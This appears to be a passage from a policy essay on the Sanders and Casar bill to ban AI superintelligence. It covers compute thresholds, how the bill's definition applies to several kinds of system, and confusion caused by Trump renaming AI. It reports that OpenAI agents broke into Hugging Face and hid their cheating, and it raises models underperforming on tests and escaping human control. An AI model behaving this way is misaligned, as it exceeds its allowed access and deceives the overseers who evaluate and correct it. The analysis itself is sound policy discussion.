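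The size of the threshold also makes a large difference. In the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed a testing programme under the Department of Energy. Legisletter's *S. 2938* puts the bill's threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure in the Sanders and Casar bill. A developer with the same ten thousand chips would need more than nine months to reach it. A training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be subject to the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill but would not need a test under Hawley's. Neither figure marks a known point at which AI becomes superintelligent.

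Tests of ability come closer to what legislators care about, but developers have to train a model at least partly before anyone can test it, and by then a ban on development may already have failed. A model might also do worse on a test than it could, or gain new abilities later when somebody connects it to better tools. Laboratories can test smaller models and extrapolate to larger ones, but then the law would depend on a forecast.

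The third possible measure is the share of AI research that AI does itself. This tracks the danger in Good's intelligence explosion more closely than compute does, and regulators could start recording it now. They would have to decide what to record, since lines of code, experiments run and time saved can produce very different results, and they would depend on companies for most of the figures.

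Sanders and Casar combine these approaches, basing the pause on compute and the permanent ban on abilities. That seems better than relying on one alone, but it attaches the harshest penalties to the vaguest terms, and American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. The recklessness requirement may protect a developer whose model becomes more capable than anyone expected, but a cautious developer would still not know from it where to stop.

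### Three systems under one definition

The table applies the 23 September definition to particular systems to show where the difficulties are. It separates the definition's two halves from the precursor traits and includes two narrow systems, one harmless and one dangerous.

| System | Exceeds people across most domains | Could destroy or disempower humanity | Has a precursor trait |
|---|---|---|---|
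| Current frontier model | Depends on which people and which tasks | Nobody has shown this | Very probably |
| Chess program | No | No | No |
| Drug-design model that can also design poisons | No | Probably not by itself | Probably |
| AI that carries out AI research | Not necessarily | Unknown | Yes, if it improves itself |

A frontier model that beats the average adult at 70 tasks out of 100 and the best specialist at 20 would be superintelligent if "human" means the average adult, but not if it means the best specialist. Bostrom's two definitions differ on the same point. The sponsors' wording also omits his requirement of a large margin, so it would include a model slightly better than people in 51 domains out of 100, which is far less capable than the godlike machine in most of the scenarios.

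Ganglani thinks no current model comes close to meeting the definition, because the best ones still fail tasks that a competent intern can do. He may well be right if the comparison is with experts, but his reason does not establish this, because a model can fail some of an intern's tasks and still outperform people in most domains.

The ban on precursor traits is more likely to affect today's models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide their cheating, so they displayed at least two of the listed traits. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* correctly says that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The department is supposed to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could repair some models instead of destroying them. But the bill could still restrict systems well short of superintelligence.

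The chess program is easy to classify, but a narrow model that can design a pathogen is harder. Ganglani argues that such a model might count as superintelligence because it meets the second half of the definition, though not the first. His argument is persuasive if "sufficient capabilities" includes what a person could do with the model's help. However, Stan describes the second half as covering a system able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. A program that only proposes molecules cannot release them, so it is not superintelligence on that reading.

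It would probably still have a precursor trait, because it could help somebody make a weapon. A model that predicts which molecules are poisonous so that chemists can avoid them could also help a murderer choose one. Casar says he is excited about medical breakthroughs from AI. To protect them, the department would have to decide how much help with a weapon is too much, given what a competent chemist could already find in a library.

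An AI system that carries out AI research could fall outside the definition of superintelligence. It might be brilliant at designing and training models but mediocre at law, medicine and politics, and so fail the "most domains" test. Yet it is the system most likely to produce a successor that passes. To cover such a system, the bill relies on its precursor clause, whose reach depends largely on what counts as self-improvement.

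Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* says the bill targets AI that builds better versions of itself "without human input". On a literal reading, a company could avoid the ban by having an employee approve each new version with a click. Without that condition, the ban might cover automated searches for better training settings, in which a computer tries hundreds of combinations and keeps the one that works best. Ganglani calls such searches a weak form of self-improvement.

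A regulator could instead ask how much longer the same improvement would take if people did the research without AI. There is little reason to prohibit the work if the difference is a week, but if it is ten years, an employee's signature does little to keep people in control. The difference would be hard to measure, but it concerns the actual danger, and a company could not change it by adding a button for an employee to approve the work.

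### The government's new name for AI

Trump announced the new name in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly, saying that "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake". He called "super" the "much more accurate term" and hoped that other countries would adopt it in their documents too. He also said "We will only encourage superintelligence", apparently meaning AI in general. Common Dreams concluded that he did not know the word already had a specific meaning.

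In his written order to federal agencies later that month, he praised the technology's "limitless opportunities". None of these reasons concerns whether AI exceeds human ability, which is all "super" means in the technical term. Calling a spreadsheet tool that guesses the next entry in a column "super" does not describe it more accurately, though Trump's complaint about "artificial" is understandable, since the word can mean fake as well as man-made.

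The order binds agencies, but it cannot change statutes or the terms used by Congress, the states, companies and newspapers. By early December, the new name appeared mainly where the White House could choose the title, as in its "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Legislators still debated "AI" bills, and a new House caucus still called its subject "AI safety". Trump himself had switched between names at the United Nations, where Roll Call quotes him saying "whoever wins AI", then "SI", then "superintelligence". Counting the terms used in new federal rules and notices would show how consistently agencies follow the order.

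China has its own reasons to avoid the American name for the dialogue. Its account of the November meeting between Trump and Xi described their concern as the safety of AI, and a literal Chinese translation of the name could mislead. HK01's headline uses 超級AI, literally "super AI", for the hypothetical system that Sanders and Casar want to ban. A Hong Kong reader who saw a similar phrase in the dialogue's title might reasonably think the two governments were negotiating only about that system.

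### Confusion that has happened and confusion that may

The clearest recorded misunderstanding is between Trump and Casar. After Trump promised to encourage superintelligence, Casar answered that experts believed superintelligence could "kill countless numbers of people" and that Trump wanted to encourage it. Casar quoted the promise fairly, but he meant the hypothetical machine, while Trump apparently meant an industry. Someone who heard only this exchange could think the president had endorsed building a machine that might escape human control. Casar's criticism has some force because Trump does oppose limits that might prevent such a machine, but opposing those limits is not the same as choosing to build it.

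In a second case, the trade site Broadband Breakfast ran an Associated Press story under the headline *Bernie Sanders Unveils Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence* (2026), although the story's first sentence correctly refers to artificial superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times published the same story with the correct term in its headline. The mistake appeared the day after Trump's speech, but an editor could easily have shortened the term without having heard of the renaming. The mistake shows that people can take the proposal for a ban on all AI, but not whether the new official usage makes this more common.

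Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which suggests that he expected this misunderstanding or had already encountered it. But the bill would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, so he would have needed to explain the difference whatever the government called the technology.

Other problems are still predictions. If an official warns that "superintelligence could escape human control", listeners used to the government's vocabulary may think the warning is about the chatbot on their phones. People who hear that the government already uses "Super Intelligence" to process forms may conclude that superintelligence already exists and is harmless. Opponents of a ban on superintelligence could also present the ban, honestly or not, as a plan to take away ordinary AI tools.

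"Super Intelligence" and "superintelligence" sound the same and differ in writing only by capital letters and a space. Reporters who transcribed Trump's speech had to choose a spelling, and Common Dreams used both. A survey could test how much this matters by asking some people whether they support a ban on superintelligence and asking others the same question with a definition. If the definition changed support more among people who had heard about the renaming, it would be reasonable to attribute part of the confusion to the new name.

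Courts are less likely than voters to make this mistake. If Congress passed the Sanders and Casar bill, judges would apply its definition, regardless of how agencies described AI in their own documents. The risk is greater earlier, when legislators and voters decide whether to support a bill they know only by its title. Drafters can reduce that risk by naming the conduct they want to stop. A rule such as "No company may let an AI train its successor without independent approval" would still need careful definitions, but people would be unlikely to mistake it for a ban on chatbots.
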